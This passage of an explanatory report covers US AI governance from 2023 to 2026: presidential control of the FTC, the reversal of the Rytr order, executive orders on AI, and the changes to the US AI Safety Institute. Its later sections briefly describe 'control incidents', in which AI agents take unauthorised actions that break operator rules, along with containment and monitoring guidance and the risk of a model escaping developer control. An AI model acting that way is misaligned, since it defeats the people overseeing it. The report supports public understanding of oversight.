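On the same day, however, the Court upheld the removal protection of governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, by five votes to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Trump had tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before she took office. Cook can stay in the job until the lower courts finish with the case, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

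The majority treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history. It saw the Fed as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which influenced monetary policy without being under full presidential control. It is unclear how strong even this protection is, because the justices declined to settle what would count as a "cause" for dismissing a governor, Semafor reported.

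The economic case for insulating a central bank applies in much the same way to an AI regulator. But the constitutional exception for the bank depends on its having an eighteenth-century predecessor, and an AI regulator has none. Sotomayor asked why the principle should cover only agencies that influence monetary policy, and the majority gave no reason apart from history.

### Control without dismissal

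On 18 February 2025, a month before dismissing the commissioners, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). Earlier presidents had exempted independent agencies from full White House review of their rules. The new order requires these agencies to send every significant regulation to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's office, before publishing it. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

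This review applies to regulations, so a halt order addressed to a single firm would probably not be subject to it. The White House could still block or rewrite a general rule that set out when an agency may halt a model. Without such a rule, firms would have to guess the grounds for a halt.

Other parts of the executive order can affect individual cases. The president's budget director must check independent agencies' spending against presidential priorities and may forbid them to spend money on particular activities, if the law allows. The director might therefore stop an FTC chair from spending money on an investigation of a favoured AI company. Chairs must also coordinate their priorities with the White House, and each agency must employ a White House liaison.

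The clause on legal interpretation could be the most powerful. It binds every employee of the executive branch to the president's and the attorney general's opinions on the law, including in court. They may not present a different view as the government's position without permission. Suppose the FTC wanted to stop a model that could help criminals make a weapon, but the attorney general decided that the likely victims were not "consumers" under the law on unfair practices. The FTC's lawyers could not argue otherwise, and the case might never reach a judge who might disagree with the attorney general.

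Selin's comparison with the 2007–08 survey suggested that White House influence depends more on reviewing an agency's decisions than on controlling who leads it. If that still holds, the executive order may affect everyday decisions more than the Supreme Court's ruling. The comparison is weak evidence for the present, though, because presidents at the time were not dismissing commissioners without cause. The two forms of control also strengthen each other. A commissioner with removal protection could have defied the executive order and perhaps kept the job, but after the ruling the president can dismiss anyone who defies it. The next president could revoke the executive order unilaterally, but undoing the ruling would take a new decision by the Court or a constitutional amendment.

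### How the FTC lifted its order against Rytr

The FTC has already cancelled one restriction on an AI product in response to White House policy. Rytr is a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, which had a feature for writing customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving subscribers a tool for deceiving consumers. The case was one of five in a campaign called Operation AI Comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith. On 16 December 2024 the commission's three Democrats approved a consent order, a binding settlement, that banned Rytr from offering any AI service for generating reviews. The two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

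A year later, on 22 December 2025, the commission cancelled the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons. First, the original complaint did not describe a breach of the law, because Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as drafting a genuine review, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with it. Second, a ban not based on a legal violation unduly burdened AI innovation. The commissioners cited Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI and the AI Action Plan that followed, which included an instruction for the FTC to review all its past orders for such burdens.

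Nobody voted against the reversal. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported that Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were then the commission's only members. The dismissals probably made a difference, because if Slaughter and Bedoya had stayed and voted as they did in 2024, the vote would have tied 2–2 and the ban would have stayed in force at least until Trump filled the seat Holyoak had left.

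Ferguson had made the same legal argument in 2024, when a Democrat was president and he was in the minority, so it would be wrong to conclude that the White House forced the commissioners to spare a guilty firm. He had said that if Rytr was liable, so were the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, since people can use all of these to produce a false advertisement. That is a serious argument, and a neutral judge might have accepted it, but no judge considered it because Rytr agreed to the reversal and nobody else was a party to the case. When a firm and the agency both want to lift a restriction, the agency can lift it without anyone contesting the decision.

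The argument may also limit what the FTC can do about more capable models. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the FTC's announcement that condemning a technology because someone could misuse it was inconsistent with the law. Nearly every advanced model has honest uses, even a model that could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. Under its current reasoning, the FTC would need more than proof that a model has a dangerous capability. For example, it could show that the developer knew or should have known that a particular customer would use the model to break the law.

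The White House told the FTC to review every order, so the review also covers older AI settlements such as those with Everalbum and Rite Aid. The legal blog Inside Privacy described the Rytr reversal as the first FTC action to carry out the AI Action Plan. But the commissioners said they would keep pursuing firms that lie about their AI, and cited with approval a January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

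### Accountability and favouritism

Roberts defended presidential control on grounds of accountability, writing that people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when power is used badly. He added that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress. The FTC was never free of politics, and Sotomayor herself accepted that its priorities had shifted from one administration to the next, partly because the president chooses the chair.

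This defence works well when the government issues a halt order, because the president will have to explain it. It is much weaker when an agency has good grounds for a halt but quietly drops the matter, because voters will probably never hear about it. A second-term president also cannot run again, so voters can punish only the president's party.

The main objection is that enforcement will follow the president's interests. Slaughter told NPR that independence lets commissioners decide cases on the facts and the merits. Sotomayor warned that without it a president could use agencies to punish enemies and reward allies. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared some of this worry. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but asked whether it could also survive coordinated hostile action by several others.

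Favouritism of this kind would give both the president's friends and enemies less reason to spend money on safety. The ruling makes such treatment easier, but it is not evidence that any president has used the FTC this way against an AI developer. The commission's recent demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic could be the start of either proper enforcement or political pressure.

### What the ruling leaves in place

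The FTC and similar agencies keep all the powers that Congress gave them. If the president wanted the FTC to act against an AI firm, it could still investigate the firm, sue it and ask a judge for an injunction. It might act faster, since the president could remove a commissioner who was holding up the case. Congress could take back some of these powers, but Gorsuch pointed out that the president would probably veto the bill. Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

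Courts can still review what the agencies do, but this does more to protect firms from unjustified halts than to ensure that justified ones happen. A firm that receives an unjustified FTC order can appeal. Gorsuch urged the Court to be stricter with agencies that claim extraordinary powers under vague laws, and an AI developer would surely argue that the FTC is doing this if it halts a frontier model under a general ban on "unfair" practices. But the majority repeated that the executive branch decides "how aggressively to pursue legal actions", so a judge is unlikely to make the FTC bring a case that the president wants it to drop.

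The ruling does not apply to state officials, such as state attorneys general, because it rests on the president's authority over the federal executive branch.

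## What happens to AI rules made by executive order when the government changes?

When a new president revokes an AI rule made by executive order, companies can stop following it the same day. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a rule that required AI developers to report how they trained and tested their largest models. Agencies kept some of the work they had done under the old order, mostly where the new government found it useful. Policy changed direction again in 2026 under the same president, so a firm can't assume the rules will last even until the next election.

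### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Congress had passed no law on AI safety, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. The order therefore presents its requirement to report safety tests as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" (Federal Register, 2023).

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". A later Commerce document on govinfo defines these as large general models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Developers had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights from theft. They also had to report the results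 of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, these results had to include any tests on biological weapons, hacking or a model's ability to copy itself.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size would need at least 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to train a model at the main threshold.

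Under these rules, a company could train any model it liked as long as it reported, and no official could stop a model. But officials have to learn of a danger before they can order a halt, and these reports could have revealed a worrying test result before the model's release.

Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the duty more durable. Once final, the regulation would probably have outlasted the executive order for a while, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before it repeals a regulation. Commerce had not finished it when Biden left office.

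### What ended in January 2025 and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. He did so in Executive Order 14148 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was 59th on the list, between one on Covid vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

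The duties to report training runs, security measures, test results and computing clusters ended at once. So did Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so a later president could use it to order the reports again.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, whose stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It did not replace the old duty on firms with a new one. Trump told senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actions that stood in the way of this policy. Agency heads would then "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions where the law allowed. He also gave the White House budget director 60 days to revise two memos on how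 agencies use and buy AI, but did not order their withdrawal.

The government's AI safety institute also kept testing models, later under new names. Biden's order had based its cloud rules on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama declared in 2015, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that this emergency remained in effect. Biden's order on AI infrastructure, signed six days before he left office, lasted until July 2025, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Roughly speaking, the duties that burdened companies ended first, and the new government kept what it could use itself.

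### The AI Diffusion Rule

Biden's officials put one AI measure in a sturdier legal form than an executive order. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation whose main requirements were due to start on 15 May. The rule expanded licensing for advanced chips to the whole world (BTW Media, *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*) and added a control on model weights (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*).

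On 13 May, two days before the deadline, Commerce told its enforcement officials not to enforce the new requirements and said that a regulation would formally rescind them later. That regulation was still pending ten months later, although people usually call the May announcement the rescission of the rule. Commerce sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. In the official agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the administration had promised "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. Commerce had called Biden's version "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people who knew the new draft said it seemed quite burdensome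 too.

A regulation that should have taken months to repeal therefore lost its effect in a day, through an instruction to staff. Officials could withdraw that instruction just as quickly. A regulation that set out the grounds for halting a model could lose its effect in the same way, so it would protect those grounds less than it seems to.

### The Action Plan and the order against state laws

Trump published his AI Action Plan, the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), in July 2025. In its opening statement, he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan mainly applies to the government, not private companies, according to AGORA's AI policy database entry, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It still affected some firms, as when the FTC cited it in cancelling the ban on Rytr's review tool. Trump also issued three executive orders with the plan. One lets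 federal agencies buy only language models that put accuracy and "ideological neutrality" first, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Developers that don't sell to the government can ignore that order.

By then many of the binding AI rules left in the United States were state laws, and Trump turned to those next. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which the White House published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he recalled revoking "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". He also singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results (Federal Register).

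State laws have been much harder for Trump to remove than Biden's executive order was, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Trump could challenge state laws in court and ask Congress to override them, and he wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress". The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the Colorado law. But states were still passing AI laws in June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

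### The return to oversight in 2026

The government became more interested in oversight after AI models got much better at hacking. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. Hardin (2026) called Anthropic's Mythos model "a wakeup call" in *White House working group on AI*, a statement from the campaign group Future of Life Institute.

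Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He signed on 2 June, after the government had cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The rest of the order may have changed little, since Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May.

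The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a policy of promoting innovation and security "by working collaboratively with the private sector". The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section on this review states that it cannot be used as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

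That promise covers only one section of the order, and another clause preserves all the powers departments already have by law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic, so a firm that had taken the order to mean the government would not block a model would have been wrong.

Nobody can sue to make the government follow the order either. If the director never named a covered model, a citizen or a rival company couldn't use the order to force a decision. Executive Orders 14148 and 14179 contain the same limit.

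Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but said that the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien 2026, Associated Press). His criticism is only partly fair, because Biden had required developers to report their own test results, whereas the new order lets government experts examine the model itself, which could reveal more. But Biden's order was compulsory and covered biological weapons and self-copying as well as hacking.

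### The voluntary pact of September 2026

On 29 September, after the summer's hacking incidents, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said it was only "a start".

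*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and a separate internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess these controls, and an independent committee of the company's board will oversee everyone involved. No government official has a role in any of the four layers. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

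In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a four-member team led by Jay Clayton, a former head of the US financial markets regulator. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the team's job as coordinating federal policy and dealing with industry and public groups. Trump created the team himself, so he or a successor could abolish it without asking Congress.

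### What bound firms, and who could undo it

In less than three years, federal policy moved from compulsory reporting to removing obstacles and then to a security review, without a new statute on advanced models.

| Measure | Did it bind AI developers? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes, above the computing threshold | The president alone; Trump did so in January 2025 |
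| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Yes on paper, but Commerce stopped enforcement before the main requirements began | Commerce, by a new regulation, or in practice by not enforcing it |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | No, it directed agencies | The president alone |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No, it directed agencies | The president alone |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | No, it directed agencies to act against state laws | The president alone |
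| Review order, June 2026 | No, developers choose whether to take part | The president alone |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Only morally | Any signatory, by ignoring it |

Only the two measures from Biden's presidency put legal duties on developers, and neither lasted long. The reporting duty existed for less than 15 months. A developer that plans to spend a year building a model and another year selling it could reasonably expect the rules to change in that time.

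### Is it better for the rules to be flexible?

AI changes so fast that a detailed law could soon be out of date. Biden's threshold was based on the computing power used in training, while the June 2026 order is based on what a model can do, which is probably a better guide to the danger. A statute tied to computing power alone might have missed a smaller model that was very good at hacking. The power to act by executive order let Trump drop oversight in 2025, but it also let him restore some of it within weeks in 2026, when Congress might have taken years.

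This is a good argument for letting officials adjust the details, but a weaker one for letting a president remove the reporting duty altogether. Biden's order required Commerce to update the technical thresholds regularly, and Congress could write the same instruction into a statute. Developers would then always have to report, even as the list of covered models changed.

Flexibility also weakens the incentive to prepare. In the earlier invented example, a firm facing the freer agency had an expected cost of $1.296 billion from breaking the rules. If the agency's power to halt a model depended on an executive order with a 50% chance of surviving until it was needed, the expected cost would fall to $648 million. Some firms would then put off expensive safety work and wait to see who won the next election. They would have another reason to wait because a few calls to the president may have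 been enough to delay the 2026 order.

A statute would not necessarily have produced more oversight, though. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. If the ban had passed, it could have blocked California's incident-reporting rules just before the hacking incidents of 2026, and Trump could not have lifted it without Congress.

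## How has the US AI Safety Institute changed since 2025?

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the Biden executive order that led to it and was still testing advanced AI models in late 2026. By then it had been renamed twice, had lost two directors within three months, and had largely stopped publishing its test results. It is the government's main civilian team for judging whether a model is dangerous, so an official considering a halt order may depend on its work.

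### A voluntary testing body inside a standards agency

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate AI firms. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute started with a budget of $10 million, and more than 280 organisations, including the major AI labs, joined its consortium.

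Congress never passed a law setting out the institute's duties, so the Commerce Secretary could rename it or change its work without congressional approval. Firms didn't have to cooperate with it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the institute test their models, and it then examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart.

### The tasks Commerce dropped, kept and added

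On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his statement (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called this language somewhat contradictory. The complaint about regulation was also odd, because the institute had never regulated anyone.

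The department did not say which tasks it was dropping, so finding out requires comparing the new list with the old work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old institute as focused on understanding AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them. The institute also originally planned standards for authenticating AI-generated content, which are not on the 2025 list. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

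CAISI kept most of its testing work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for risks to national security, help write voluntary standards and work with departments such as Defense and Energy. But Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A narrow reading of "demonstrable" would exclude some of the dangers that worry AI researchers most, such as a model escaping its developer's control, because nobody may be able to demonstrate them until they happen.

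The added tasks were mostly about foreign competition. CAISI was to compare American AI systems with those of "adversary" countries, check the adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and assess how widely people were adopting foreign AI. It was also to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". These last two tasks fit awkwardly with safety testing. If CAISI published evidence of a serious risk in an American model, it would help the European Commission restrict a product that CAISI is supposed to defend from foreign regulation.

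Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, thought the renaming was "more than cosmetic". The task list gives both views some support, but CAISI's later account of its priorities favours Stanciuc's. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment is close to the old institute's purpose.

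### Public reports on Chinese models, private tests of American ones

CAISI's published evaluations followed these priorities. In September 2025 it reported on several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, under a headline about their "shortcomings and risks". It found that they repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it compared them with. Two months later it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

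The reports became more worrying in 2026 as Chinese models improved. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with weights that anyone can download. CAISI judged that the model matched an American one from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, which put it roughly six months behind overall but only four in hacking. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, which are methods of attacking software through a flaw, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

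A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the first of two kinds of task, Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

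The second task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. Even so, the testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone gave it access to the network.

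Moonshot planned to make the model's weights downloadable by 27 July, and the report came out on 23 July. A safety institute without any power to compel was therefore still able to give companies a few days' warning before anyone could run the model without supervision.

In the same report, American models were much better at hacking than the Chinese one. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a reader can't tell how well those safeguards work. The model evaluations in NIST's news listings under the CAISI name all concern Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison.

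CAISI also tested American models, but mostly in private. In 2025 it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. By May 2026 it also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. That month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing these three agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis. The testing seems to have continued, since Transformer's sources said CAISI was working on frontier models as before.

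### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns started on a Monday and was out by Thursday. Commerce thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's anonymous sources, who said the White House had forced Burns out because officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic. The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models.

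The administration did not publicly argue that a former Anthropic employee should not run tests on Anthropic and its competitors. That argument is reasonable, but applying it would rule out many of the best candidates, because much of the expertise in testing advanced models is inside a handful of companies. The administration also presumably knew where Burns had worked when it offered the job.

Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation without giving a reason. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) relays a report that the job was always meant to be temporary, although Commerce had announced him in April as "the next Director". Some in Congress suspected that the White House had pushed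 Fall out too, but the evidence for this is much weaker than in Burns's case.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became CAISI's acting director, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. He still held both jobs in November. An acting director with another agency to run has less time, and perhaps less standing, to argue for an unwelcome test result.

Despite the turnover at the top, CAISI still had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington in July, according to Transformer. Its staff included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. By November, the Associated Press was reporting staff departures, in a story carried by ABC News, but it did not say how many people had left.

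### A very small budget

The Associated Press put the body's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its regular budget was therefore no larger in 2026 than when it started, even though AI models had become far more capable and there were many more of them to test.

Transformer gives a higher figure of about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government fund for modernising technology. On that basis the British institute has five to six times as much money, and Transformer reports that it also has more than three times the staff. A loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent experts, so the $10 million without it is probably the better guide to what the American body can count on.

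OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the body more money and support, so industry hostility alone can't explain the shortage. In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules allowed, and write its duties into law. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million, but Transformer wrote in July that it had little chance of passing in that Congress. Writing the duties into law would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to abolish them quietly, but a president could still choose who carries them out.

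### The stop to public reports

In early June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. One of them was National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on computer security, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The stated reason was that the government first had to carry out Trump's executive order of 2 June, which includes classified tests of hacking ability.

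The Standing adds that CAISI had already published more than 40 evaluations. NIST's news listings show only a handful, so that figure probably includes private tests. If so, the public had never seen most of CAISI's evaluations, and the June instruction cut off an already small supply of public ones.

Secrecy has a serious justification. A detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers could help criminals choose their tools, and a classified test can use information about real weaknesses that the government has not made public. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted the need for the National Security Agency's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). He said that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

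The stop was not total. The only exceptions were the reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which both came out in July, after the instruction. Each report showed that a model anyone could soon download would help with hacking, so these were strange reports to release if the only worry was that attackers might learn which models are useful to them. Perhaps officials treated Chinese models differently because their developers were not part of the new American testing process. Or they may have been more willing to publish bad news about a foreign competitor. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

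Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, noted reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). The summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, covers ability and safeguards but not propaganda. Yet Trump had specifically asked CAISI in his AI Action Plan to study Chinese models for government talking points and publish the results "as appropriate".

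Khanna asked Lutnick to justify by 1 September the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of testing agreement documents from the website, and the block on reports. Ten days earlier, five Democratic senators had asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the testing body.

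The body seems to have stopped publishing test results for particular models after July, but it has since published other work, so the Associated Press's statement that it had stopped publishing its research is a little too strong. In October it issued guidance with two security agencies on handling incidents in which AI systems act without authorisation. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", roughly how much better people can do something with AI's help than without it, and invited comments until February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

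A president can ignore a secret test result as easily as an agency can quietly drop a case. Secrecy also makes an unjustified halt order harder to challenge. The company can publish its own tests, but outsiders have reason to discount them and no government report to compare them with.

### The second renaming

The body got its third name because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) traces the change to an executive order that month. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

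The new term applies across the federal government and doesn't reflect a judgement about this body. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. It could also cause confusion, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for an AI system far more capable than any human, whereas the government now also uses it for ordinary AI products.

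The official tasks hardly changed. The list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the list from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The main difference is that "NIST staff" replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

But CAISSI was soon working on a danger that was not on the 2025 list. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), the October guidance that CAISSI wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. Its ten recommended practices include monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity, strengthening containment before restarting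 an agent, and notifying the government.

This is recognisably AI safety work, whatever the government calls it. The summer's hacking incidents had shown that loss of control was a real risk. But all ten practices are voluntary, so a company that has an incident can decide for itself whether to shut the agent down and when to restart it.

### The move towards the White House

In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the president's science and technology office. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. Reuters did not name the three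 officials.

Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House had probably been involved for longer. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the body about six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left. Cairncross's part in the June instruction on publishing fits that account.

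CAISSI is not legally independent, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Commerce said in 2025 that it would continue to operate within NIST, and both NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page and the October guidance describe it as part of NIST. On paper, its director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. The director has no fixed term or protection from removal, and CAISSI has no funding of its own, so the White House faced no legal barrier to taking more control.

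Critics told the Associated Press they feared political interference with decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest. Others argued that working near the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

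The case for more influence is stronger so far than the case for more money. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a peripheral part in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June, even though it had apparently tested one of them days earlier. A technically excellent report is useless if the people making the decision don't read it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in Transformer's view the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. As for money, CAISI's annual budget was still $10 million in November, and Congress would have to approve a lasting increase.

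Critics fear that the White House will change CAISI's findings or silence the body. No published evidence shows that anyone in the White House has changed a finding. There is good evidence of silencing, since officials told CAISI to stop publishing. One of those officials, Cairncross, was also one of the two people its leaders were now due to report to. If someone did start altering findings, outsiders would struggle to notice while the originals remained secret.

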